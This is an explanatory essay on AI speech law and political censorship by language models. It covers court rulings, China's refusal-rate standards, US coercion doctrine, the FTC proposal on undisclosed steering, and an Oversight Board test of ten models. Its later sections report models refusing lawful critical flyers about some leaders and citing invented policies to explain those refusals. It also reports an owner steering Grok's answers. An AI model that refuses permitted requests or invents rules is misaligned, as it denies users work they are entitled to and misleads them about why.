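The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did so in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google. The developer asked the court to dismiss the claims, relying on its users' First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote rather than on its own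 right to speak. It argued that the rulings that protect books, films and video games should protect a language model too.

Judge Anne Conway rejected the defendants' First Amendment argument on 21 May 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but not yet that there was any speech for them to receive. She wrote that the defendants had listed other media that the law protects without explaining how a chatbot resembles them, and that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

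The judge said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Courthouse News went further than the order when it reported a finding that language models are not speech. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the judge's short analysis had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake.

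No appeals court considered the objection, so the only ruling is one trial judge's order, which left the question undecided. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar lawsuits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

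A Georgia court seemed to take the opposite view in the same month as Conway's order. ChatGPT had generated a false accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, and the judge applied ordinary defamation law, including a First Amendment standard, before ruling for OpenAI. *The Listener's First Amendment* interprets this as treating the output like a publisher's speech, although the court never addressed the question directly.

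The argument Character Technologies chose is more revealing than the result. Goldman remarks that if the defendants weren't claiming to be publishers, it is hard to see what their role under the First Amendment was. A company that didn't claim to be the publisher of a harmful answer, but defended a refusal as its own editorial decision not to speak, would be claiming authorship only when that suited it.

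### The user and the reader

Volokh and colleagues put more weight on users. People use models to draft text that they edit and publish under their own names, much as they use cameras to record the police and then show others what happened. American appeals courts have protected such recording because it makes later speech possible. The word "press" in the First Amendment also refers to a technology that makes speech possible. On this view, the flyer would be the user's expression even though a program chose the words.

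Their main argument is that readers can have a right to receive a text even if its source has no right to speak. In 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights of their own, but the Court relied on the rights of the Americans it was addressed to. The Court has also protected advertisements for drug prices because of the information they gave customers. If readers have a right to propaganda from a foreign government, or to a book by an author who died centuries ago, the lack of a human speaker seems a poor reason to deny them a text by a program.

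Bassini reaches a similar conclusion from European law. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects the freedom to receive information. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), Turkey had blocked all of YouTube to stop access to ten pages. The European Court of Human Rights let three law professors complain as users of the site, although the order wasn't aimed at them, and ruled in their favour.

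Sceptics reply that having a reader doesn't turn something into speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares model output with a falling tree, which doesn't become a speaker because somebody hears it. On this view, speech requires someone who intended to communicate. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) warns that constitutional protection could also have dire consequences for lawmakers trying to write safety rules. The tree comparison is a weak account of what readers lose, because a model, unlike a falling tree, can often tell them what the Thai constitution provides. *The Listener's First Amendment* proposes asking whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, which a court can judge without a theory of the machine's mind.

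The second premise therefore holds, at least for the reader, if it means that people have a right to receive such text when a government tries to stop them. Critics of developers need to show more than that, because in *Lamont* and *Cengiz* a government stood between a reader and a willing source. Volokh and colleagues likewise illustrate their argument with a hypothetical state law against AI output that criticises the government. When a developer declines to produce the flyer, the source itself is unwilling. The right to read a newspaper without interference does not oblige anyone to print one, just as the right to film the police does not oblige a company to make cameras.

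The law sometimes imposes such duties, but mostly on states. For example, the European court has held states responsible for impartial and accurate public broadcasting. Bassini reports that European national courts disagree about whether users can invoke free expression against a platform, while American courts have refused to treat platforms as arms of the state. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to consider users' rights when they enforce their terms, but legislators did not write it with chatbots in mind.

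### The authors of the training text

The journalists who wrote about the Thai monarchy expressed something, so the second premise holds for them. It is harder to show that a refusal restricts their expression, because their articles remain wherever they published them. A refusal would hold back other people's words if a chatbot's output consisted entirely of their information from the web, as some participants in the American debate over liability argue. But a new flyer isn't an article that any of those people wrote, and Volokh has argued that such software creates messages that no third party ever expressed.

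Not every author wants their work used to train language models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its work. A publisher that objects to a model learning from its articles has little basis for calling it censorship when a developer leaves them out of the training data.

Authors can be harmed if readers stop visiting the original sources. Volokh and colleagues cite research that found a large fall in traffic to Stack Overflow, a forum for programming questions, after the release of ChatGPT. A reporter whose findings a popular chatbot never passes on may lose much of her audience, even though all her work remains published. This is a loss of distribution rather than of speech, and how much it matters depends on how many people rely on the chatbot.

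### Writing it yourself or going elsewhere

Developers' best defence is that a company that declines to write a text silences nobody. The user can write the flyer herself, ask a friend, hire a designer or try another chatbot. She can publish it wherever she likes, and the developer can't fine her or take it down. A state that bans the flyer can do both, which is why Schenck's case was much worse. Developers who make this defence dispute the third premise. They accept that they control their models but deny that this amounts to control over the user.

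The argument that a refused user can still write the text herself or look elsewhere is convincing when she already knows what she wants to say, but less so when she wants to find something out. A student who has never heard of the killings around Tiananmen Square cannot write the missing answer herself, and she has to suspect that something is missing before she looks elsewhere.

Critics also reply that a user who is refused may have no other model to turn to. Ball and Hackemann describe an oligopoly of a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. They cite a six-country survey in which the share of respondents using generative AI weekly rose from 18 to 34 percent between 2024 and 2025, with looking for information the most common use. But whether the companies refuse the same things matters more than how many there are. Two companies with opposite policies would serve the user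 better than twenty that all turned down her flyer. Their policies could easily converge, since they face many of the same lawsuits and the same risk of bad publicity.

Ball and Hackemann want competition for the same reason people want several newspapers. No single model is likely to be neutral, so users need others to compare it with. Competition works only if some company wants the customers that others reject, and serving people who want flyers about Thailand's king may not make much money. Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, don't depend on a company wanting those customers. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. The best commercial model may be far ahead on difficult work, but nobody needs it to write a flyer. However, most people need a company to run the open model for them, and that company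 may add its own restrictions.

Another reply is that a user who leaves one writing app for another may get the same refusal if both companies rent the same model. Wang and Göksel warn that restrictions inside a model can have unexpected effects as more software comes to depend on it. This reply also answers the objection that a right to receive needs a willing source. Suppose a human rights group builds a service for writing protest flyers, and the developer's fixed rules prevent the model from naming the king. The group wants to supply the flyer and the user wants it, so the developer stands between them much as the post office did in *Lamont*, except that the developer is a company whose model the group chose to rent.

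The group can look for a different supplier, and the threat of losing customers may make developers more flexible. With an open-weight model, the group could remove the refusal once and offer the modified model to everyone. It would be harder to restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data. Wang and Göksel point out that the developers of even popular open models, such as DeepSeek and Llama, disclose little about how they chose that data, so the group might not know what to restore.

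The most serious reply is that users can't respond to a hidden restriction by switching models. An open refusal is the easiest kind of restriction to defend because the user knows to try elsewhere. A description of the king that omits the accusations against him gives the user no reason to look further, and competing models won't help if she is satisfied with the first. Competition does at least give researchers other models for comparison. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of suppressed information that don't need a developer's cooperation. Published weights let researchers examine a model more closely, but Wang and Göksel note that retraining one to check its developer's account of the data is usually too expensive.

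### Ghostwriters, word processors and libraries

Hardly anyone would say that a ghostwriter who turns down a politician's memoir has censored him. If a word processor blocked one sentence of the same memoir, people would be outraged. Yet the politician has alternatives in both cases, and better ones in the second, since he can finish the sentence with a pen. So alternatives can't be the only thing that matters. The sentence in the word processor is his, and the software company has contributed nothing to it. The ghostwriter would have to compose the words herself and perhaps spend months defending opinions she detests.

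A chatbot asked in one line for a flyer against the king resembles a ghostwriter, because it would supply nearly all the words. If the user pastes in her own flyer and asks for help with spelling, it is more like a word processor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* similarly argues that a text belongs more to the human the more predictably it follows from her choices. A journalist who drafts an opinion article and uses AI to tighten the prose is therefore still its speaker. Translation is also closer to word processing, since the user has already decided what to say. A chatbot that follows a rule against criticising monarchs can therefore be declining to write for one user and interfering with what another has already written.

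Even with the one-line request, comparing the developer to a ghostwriter makes the refusal look more defensible than it is. No employee has to write or even read the flyer, so refusing does little to protect anyone's conscience, though the company may reasonably worry about its reputation or about contributing to harm. A ghostwriter also turns down one client at a time, while a developer's rule applies to everyone who makes the same request, including people in countries where the flyer is legal.

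For readers, a library is a better comparison. A library can have many innocent reasons for not buying a book, such as having spent its budget on others. There are fewer innocent explanations for taking a book off the shelf because of its ideas, since the library already owns it, saves almost nothing by removing it, and has singled it out. The distinction isn't perfect, because a librarian can also refuse to buy a book to keep its ideas from readers.

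A model that knows little about a minor Thai court case because hardly anyone wrote about it online is like a library that never bought the book. If the developer collected the reports and then filtered them out because of what they alleged, that is closer to removing the book. Refusal tuning is closer still, since the base model could have produced the answer and the developer trained it not to. In the developer's favour, the public seldom has access to the base model, so most users haven't lost answers they could get before. Users do lose answers when a product stops responding to questions that it answered the week before. This happened when OpenAI instructed ChatGPT before the 2024 election to refuse general questions about voting procedures, if ChatGPT had answered them until then. The company may have been trying to prevent errors about polling places, which would be a much better reason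 than dislike of an idea.

### Grok and its owner

An owner may try to change a model's answers to suit his own views rather than to apply company policy. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on natalism (the view that people should have more children), left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann, relying on press reports, also attribute Grok's claims about an alleged white genocide in South Africa to deliberate changes meant to promote his agenda. Some updates had effects that are hard to attribute to any plan, such as the antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler that Grok produced after it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect".

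Newspaper owners have long imposed their views on their papers, and comparing Musk to them helps his legal case. Volokh and colleagues suggest that when a few people carefully shape a model to reflect their views, its output may well convey their ideas. By this reasoning, the more thoroughly an owner imposes his opinions, the stronger his claim to constitutional protection. Grok's praise of Hitler shows how awkward that claim can be, since an owner who wants credit for a model's political line is unlikely to want to be considered the speaker of everything that followed from it.

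The comparison with a newspaper fits Grok's users less well. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and see the same pages as everyone else. Musk's promise was public, but someone who asks Grok about birth rates doesn't normally see the instructions that shaped the answer, and may take it for a neutral summary.

Whether this is censorship depends on what the steering removes. Ball and Hackemann would class much of it as manipulation, which they consider a subtler danger than censorship. Inserting claims about South Africa into an answer is propaganda if it is meant to promote the owner's politics, but it doesn't suppress anything by itself. Training a model to leave out research on political violence because the owner dislikes the findings suppresses that research, and would meet Messina's definition of censorship even though the model never refuses.

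An answer can both promote Musk's opinion and suppress the other side, and one way to distinguish the two is to ask for the missing material. If Grok gives a fair account of the evidence against Musk's view when asked, he has promoted his opinion without suppressing the other side. If it denies that the evidence exists or gives a deliberately weak version, "censorship" is the right word. A user who doesn't think to ask will be misled in either case.

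## Government orders and pressure on what models say

Users who dislike how Elon Musk changes Grok can switch to a rival's model. Switching helps much less when a government demands the change, because the government can make the same demand of every company under its authority. Cases that involve a government are also the closest to the narrow legal meaning of censorship. The government may use a direct order, a threat, a condition in a contract, or a law that penalizes companies for some answers.

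### China's rules on model output

China's central government directly orders AI providers to restrict what their models say. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with "fake and harmful information". It also covers matters that many democracies regulate, such as discrimination, trade secrets and privacy.

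Under the measures, a provider is responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, cutting them off if necessary, and report them. Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. Companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the mainland public are exempt.

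Services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Matt Sheehan found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* supports Sheehan's view, reporting that the authorities get access to a model and test it themselves before release.

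If Sheehan is right, the system closely resembles prior restraint, except that officials approve the model and leave the company to censor individual answers. The ban on harming the nation's image would also fail the human rights test in Article 19 of the ICCPR, which does not allow states to restrict speech to protect themselves from embarrassment. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

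The state also influences the data that models learn from. Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, in 2023. Around the same time, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, was developing a "mainstream values corpus" of text that the party considers safe for training.

### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

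*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical requirements for these general duties. Most of them reappear in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2025 standard.

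The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values, including subversion and harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, defamation and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Developers prepare three sets of questions and update them at least once a month:

- **General test questions.** At least 2,000 questions cover all 31 risks. The developer samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk.
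- **Questions to refuse.** At least 500 questions cover the political and discrimination risks. In a sample of at least 300, the model must refuse at least 95 percent.
- **Questions not to refuse.** At least 500 questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. In a sample of at least 300, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

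With the smallest allowed samples, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. Under the main text of the standard, a model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered".

The limit on refusals gives some protection against over-refusal, since a developer can't satisfy the regulator with a model that declines every question about Chinese history. But the model's answers must still avoid harming the national image, and the standard calls for making answers conform better to "mainstream perception". The developer therefore has a reason to train the model to give approved answers to sensitive questions in the permitted set, which would give users a steered answer instead of a refusal. Developers also write the questions themselves,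 so they can fill the permitted set with easy ones.

The sizes and pass rates are in an appendix marked "for Reference", and Bit Wise describes the 2024 draft as a recommended standard that isn't legally binding. Developers still have good reason to follow it, because they must submit their test questions and blocked keywords when they register a model. But some may cheat. Bit Wise cites an anonymous Beijing tech worker who argues that companies can train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

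### Larger numbers in press reports

Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report that China's regulator requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions for a model, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline to answer. About half of the questions it will decline concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

| | Published minimum | *Wall Street Journal*, July 2024 |
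|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | No figure |

The newspaper reported a test set 10 to 35 times the size of the published minimum and a refusal set 10 to 20 times the minimum. A later rule change can't explain the gap, because TC260 had published the same minimums in February 2024, five months before the newspaper's report.

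Both sets of figures could be correct, because the published ones are only minimums. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, told developers that provincial regulators often ask for more than the standard requires. According to Bit Wise, NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent on forbidden ones. The newspaper gives the same range, but for questions to refuse, so NetEase's advice doesn't confirm its number. The larger figures remain one newspaper's account of practice in 2024, based at least partly on unnamed sources.

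Enforcement has continued since then. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that regulators removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts. Chatbot services including Doubao, Qwen, Yuanbao and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output. The totals don't show how much of this enforcement was political censorship, because the campaign also targeted impersonation, sexual material and harm to children, and Xinhua, the state news agency, gives no breakdown.

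### Persuasion and coercion in American law

American officials can't order a company to remove lawful criticism of the president from its model's answers. They can say publicly that they dislike an answer, and the company may agree. Three Supreme Court cases help distinguish permissible persuasion from threats that violate the First Amendment.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer followed up to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. Four publishers sued and won, because the Supreme Court looked at the practical effect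 of the notices and found a system of informal censorship.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not use their power to coerce others into punishing or suppressing its speech. It treated four things as useful evidence of coercion: the official's authority, the wording of the message, any reference to consequences and the recipient's reaction. The Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

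*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to bring such cases. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had started before many of the officials' contacts with them, so the plaintiffs couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials or show that they were likely to be harmed the same way again. The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people's posts, but the Court said that a listener needs a concrete connection to the silenced speaker.

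Ball and Hackemann describe growing pressure from the Trump administration on technology companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. An official's speech calling a chatbot biased would normally be persuasion. If a regulator privately offered to drop an unrelated investigation in exchange for chatbot answers more favorable to the president, the case would look much like *Vullo*. Most real cases would probably fall between these two, such as an official publicly complaining about a chatbot's answer while the company that makes it is bidding for government contracts.

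*Murthy* makes it hard for users of language models to sue. Someone whose model refuses to write a flyer against the president knows about the refusal, but she would have to show that an official caused it. That would be hard to prove because developers change their models often and for many reasons. Someone who gets a steered answer may not even know that she has anything to sue over. The developer is in the best position to sue, since it received the threat, but it may find it easier to edit the model quietly than to fight its regulator. The NRA sued New York when Lloyd's didn't, but a user who is refused a flyer has no comparable organisation behind her.

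### Conditions on what the government buys

The administration has more freedom to set terms for models when it is the customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order sets out two principles for the language models they buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gives DEI as its example of a dogma that models must not favour.

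A government has to choose which software to buy, and a tax office can reasonably insist on a model that answers tax questions without political commentary. The order lets sellers meet its neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as their system prompts. It doesn't prohibit anyone from selling a politically slanted model to the public.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency may specify how a chatbot it buys answers, but it would have a much weaker legal case for requiring the seller to change the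 public version too.

A company may change the public version anyway. Training and testing two versions of a model costs more than maintaining one, and a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer not to sell a consumer product that officials call woke. A separate system prompt for government customers would be cheaper, but it might not be enough if officials object to something the model learned in training. If the company did change the public version, a purchasing rule would shape the answers its users get, even though the rule doesn't apply to them.

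### The FTC's case against undisclosed steering

A second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, is meant to limit state regulation of AI. It required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". In response, the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026.

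The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as possible. Its statement quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence, according to FKKS's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). In the FTC's view, users therefore reasonably expect accurate answers. A company that secretly trains its model towards an ideological goal violates that expectation and may be engaging in a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

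To prove deception, the FTC need not show that anyone was actually deceived, as Free Press (2026) explains in its comment on the proposal. It must still show a misrepresentation or omission that mattered and was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The proposal excludes ordinary hallucinations, which result from technical limits, but a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur.

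A company may steer its model if it truthfully tells users what the model is designed to do, prominently enough to change what they expect. Arnold & Porter note that a disclosure may not be enough if it is "buried in terms of service" or if it is a single notice that later marketing contradicts. By this reasoning, an open refusal to write a flyer should raise little concern, since the user can see that she didn't get one. Musk's public promise to "fix" Grok probably wouldn't count as adequate disclosure if the company also marketed Grok as neutral.

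Under the FTC's proposal, complying with state law would not excuse a company for deceiving its users. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it says could make a company liable for discriminatory results when customers use its products. The FTC says a company that alters its model's answers to avoid that liability without telling users may be deceiving them, and that federal law may override a state law that requires the deception. States can reply that the two laws don't conflict, because a company could comply with the anti-discrimination rule and tell its users that it does.

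Calvert objects that "all but one of the examples the FTC offers are hypothetical". The same sentence appears in BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), which adds that the one real case concerned misleading claims that an AI tool could replace human customer service staff. That was ordinary false advertising, unrelated to ideology. The FTC therefore has no evidence that secret steering for political ends is widespread. This doesn't make its legal theory wrong, because such steering would be worth prohibiting before it became common. Calvert contrasts the FTC's hypothetical examples with the Oversight Board's findings on refusals to criticise repressive governments, which come from actual tests.

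Proving a violation would also be difficult. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the agency has no test for telling an honest mistake from deliberate steering. Internal documents would be better evidence of intent than odd answers from a model, and the FTC can legally demand them.

The FTC's proposed policy statement isn't final. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until 31 July, and PYMNTS reports that the agency has given no date for a final version. Even a final version would have limited force, because policy statements are the FTC's least binding tool, according to BCLP.

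### When a rule against steering becomes censorship

A rule that only requires companies to be honest about a model's aims isn't censorship in any useful sense. A company could still sell a socialist or libertarian chatbot if it disclosed the slant. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* reads the rule this narrowly, as covering what companies promise about their chatbots rather than every answer the chatbots give. A company that promises neutrality but deliberately trains its model to favour liberal views has deceived its customers, regardless of the merits of those views.

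Even the narrow reading may require officials to judge political content. In 2004 two advocacy groups asked the FTC to act against Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the chairman at the time, declined because the agency couldn't assess the slogan without assessing the news itself, and he said the First Amendment left that task to the public. An agency that investigates whether a chatbot is as objective as its advertising claims has the same problem, unless it has documents in which the company admits what it was doing.

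Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue more broadly that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. This objection is weak when a company trains its model to give a false date for an election, because anyone can check the date. It is much stronger for the FTC's own example of a developer who distorts facts to correct "historical injustices". An official who calls an answer about slavery or colonialism distorted needs some idea of the undistorted answer, and historians disagree about which causes and consequences deserve emphasis.

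The FTC may also mistake improvements for distortions. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the agency wrongly assumes attempts to reduce bias make a system less accurate. Suppose a hiring tool learned from the decisions of a company that used to reject qualified women. Correcting its scores would make them match those past decisions less closely, but they would probably predict better who can do the job. Whether the correction reduces accuracy depends on what the tool is supposed to predict.

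Selective enforcement would be the clearest sign of censorship. If the FTC pursued only models with a progressive slant and ignored similar steering in the other direction, it would be suppressing answers because of their ideas, which is censorship under both Mathiesen's and Messina's definitions. The July order uses DEI as its example of dogma, which is a reason to watch for selective enforcement but doesn't show that the FTC would enforce its policy that way.

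The same article of China's measures that requires providers to uphold socialist values also requires them to improve the accuracy of their models' output, so a government can demand accuracy and orthodoxy together. The FTC's proposal is much less dangerous because a company can keep its slant if it discloses it, whereas a Chinese provider could not publish content that "harms the nation's image" even with a notice to users.

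### Liability and collateral censorship

A government can also cause suppression without choosing what to suppress. The legal scholar Jack Balkin calls it "collateral censorship" when the state makes one party liable for another's speech and the liable party blocks that speech to protect itself. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. A careful bookseller would have stocked only books he had inspected, and customers would have lost many lawful books along with the obscene ones.

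The bookseller removes too much because he bears the whole risk of a bad book but gets only a small part of the benefit of a good one. A developer has a similar incentive. Suppose a company earns a tenth of a cent for each answer to a certain kind of question, and one answer in 100 million leads to a lawsuit that costs it $1 million. The expected legal cost is one cent per answer, ten times what the company earns, so it does better by refusing. This is true even if each answer is worth a dollar to the user, because the company doesn't receive that dollar. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever users value answers much more than the company earns from them.

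Balkin's term fits best when a company refuses to edit a flyer the user wrote. It fits less well when the model would have written the whole text. Even then, the developer has little stake in any one answer, whereas an author who believes in her book might risk a lawsuit to publish it.

The FTC fears that companies will change lawful answers to avoid liability in Colorado for what their customers do with them. But the agency's own proposal could have a similar effect. Arnold & Porter warn that any perceived bias could lead to an FTC inquiry. A company may expect trouble from Colorado if it doesn't correct for bias, and from the FTC if it corrects for it without adequate disclosure. It may then decide that the safest option is to have its model decline to answer.

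It is unclear how much of this already happens. The Oversight Board's report, as Calvert quotes it, mentions companies' "risk and liability concerns" only as one possible reason for refusals to criticise governments. Companies also have a reason to let their models answer, since customers abandon products that refuse too often.

Liability also gives developers more reason to correct dangerous errors, such as a model telling a patient to take ten times the right dose. *Smith* suggests a compromise in which a company is liable only if it knew, or perhaps should have known, about the danger. That would protect careful developers from unpredictable lawsuits, but people injured by a model would have the harder task of proving what the company knew.

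Another remedy would be to limit refusals, as China's standard does, which would directly counter the incentive to refuse too much. An American version would require companies to answer lawful questions they would rather decline. Developers would probably challenge it as compelled speech, making the same claim to editorial freedom that they use to defend their refusals.

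## What models refuse to say about politics

China's rules require developers to make their models refuse some political questions, and American developers may fear lawsuits or angry officials. These pressures alone don't show how often models refuse political requests, or whether their refusals follow any government's wishes. The Oversight Board ran a large test of this in March 2026. The refused flyer against Thailand's king comes from that test.

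### Ten models and ten jurisdictions

The Board chose ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions, which it calls restrictive, enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five, which it calls permissive, have no such laws or hardly ever use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

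In each jurisdiction, the researchers picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. They sent every model seven requests about each target, five times each. Two requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing the target. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 answers.

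Classifiers sorted the answers into refusals and compliant answers. On a fresh sample of 390 answers, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between the two groups.

### Flyers and limericks

The models refused 14 percent of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions, and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for variation between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a margin of error from 2.75 to 27. The margin is wide partly because the sample had only ten jurisdictions, but even the low end is a clear difference.

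Individual models differed far more than these averages suggest. The Board's text gives rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

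These eight average about 6 and 26 percent, so the other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused much more often to bring the averages up to 14 and 34. (The Board shortens the names. Its Claude Sonnet 4 was version 4.5, and its Claude Opus 4 was version 4.1.)

The table gives some support to developers who argue that a refused user can go elsewhere. In March 2026, someone who wanted a flyer against Thailand's king could get one from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. But a user of a writing app built on Claude Sonnet 4 might not have known which model had refused her request, or that another would comply.

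Refusals to write flyers against named leaders varied by leader and by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests about each of King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and Xi Jinping. It refused four of five about Turkey's President Erdoğan, two of five about Japan's then prime minister and one of five about Chile's then president. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five about the king of Cambodia but only three of five about Xi.

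The results for Erdoğan are hard to explain if the models simply follow local law. The Board put Turkey in the restrictive group because the country enforces its laws against criticising authority, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Llama also wrote four of five against the Saudi crown prince, but refused every one against Xi and the two Southeast Asian kings.

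Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. A flyer can bring people out to protest, and some refusals mentioned this. DeepSeek-R1 declined one request about China, saying the material could "incite discord". But the models' explanations are unreliable. Every model that refused any flyers sometimes cited an invented policy against criticising particular leaders. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write against Erdoğan, it added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country."

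A user who believes the invented rule is worse off than one who is told only "I can't help with that". She will probably conclude that the company treats all politicians alike, so she will see no reason to complain that it protects some of them.

### The exception of Taiwan

Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. By the Board's figures, the ten models refused an average of about 24 percent of requests about Taiwan and 11 percent of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent.

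The Board's table for Taiwan contradicts its text on several other models. The labels appear to be swapped between the Gemini and DeepSeek rows, and between the two GPT rows. Switching them back makes the figures match the text and doesn't change the averages. If the labels were swapped, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25 percent of the requests about Taiwan and less than 3 percent of those about the other permissive jurisdictions.

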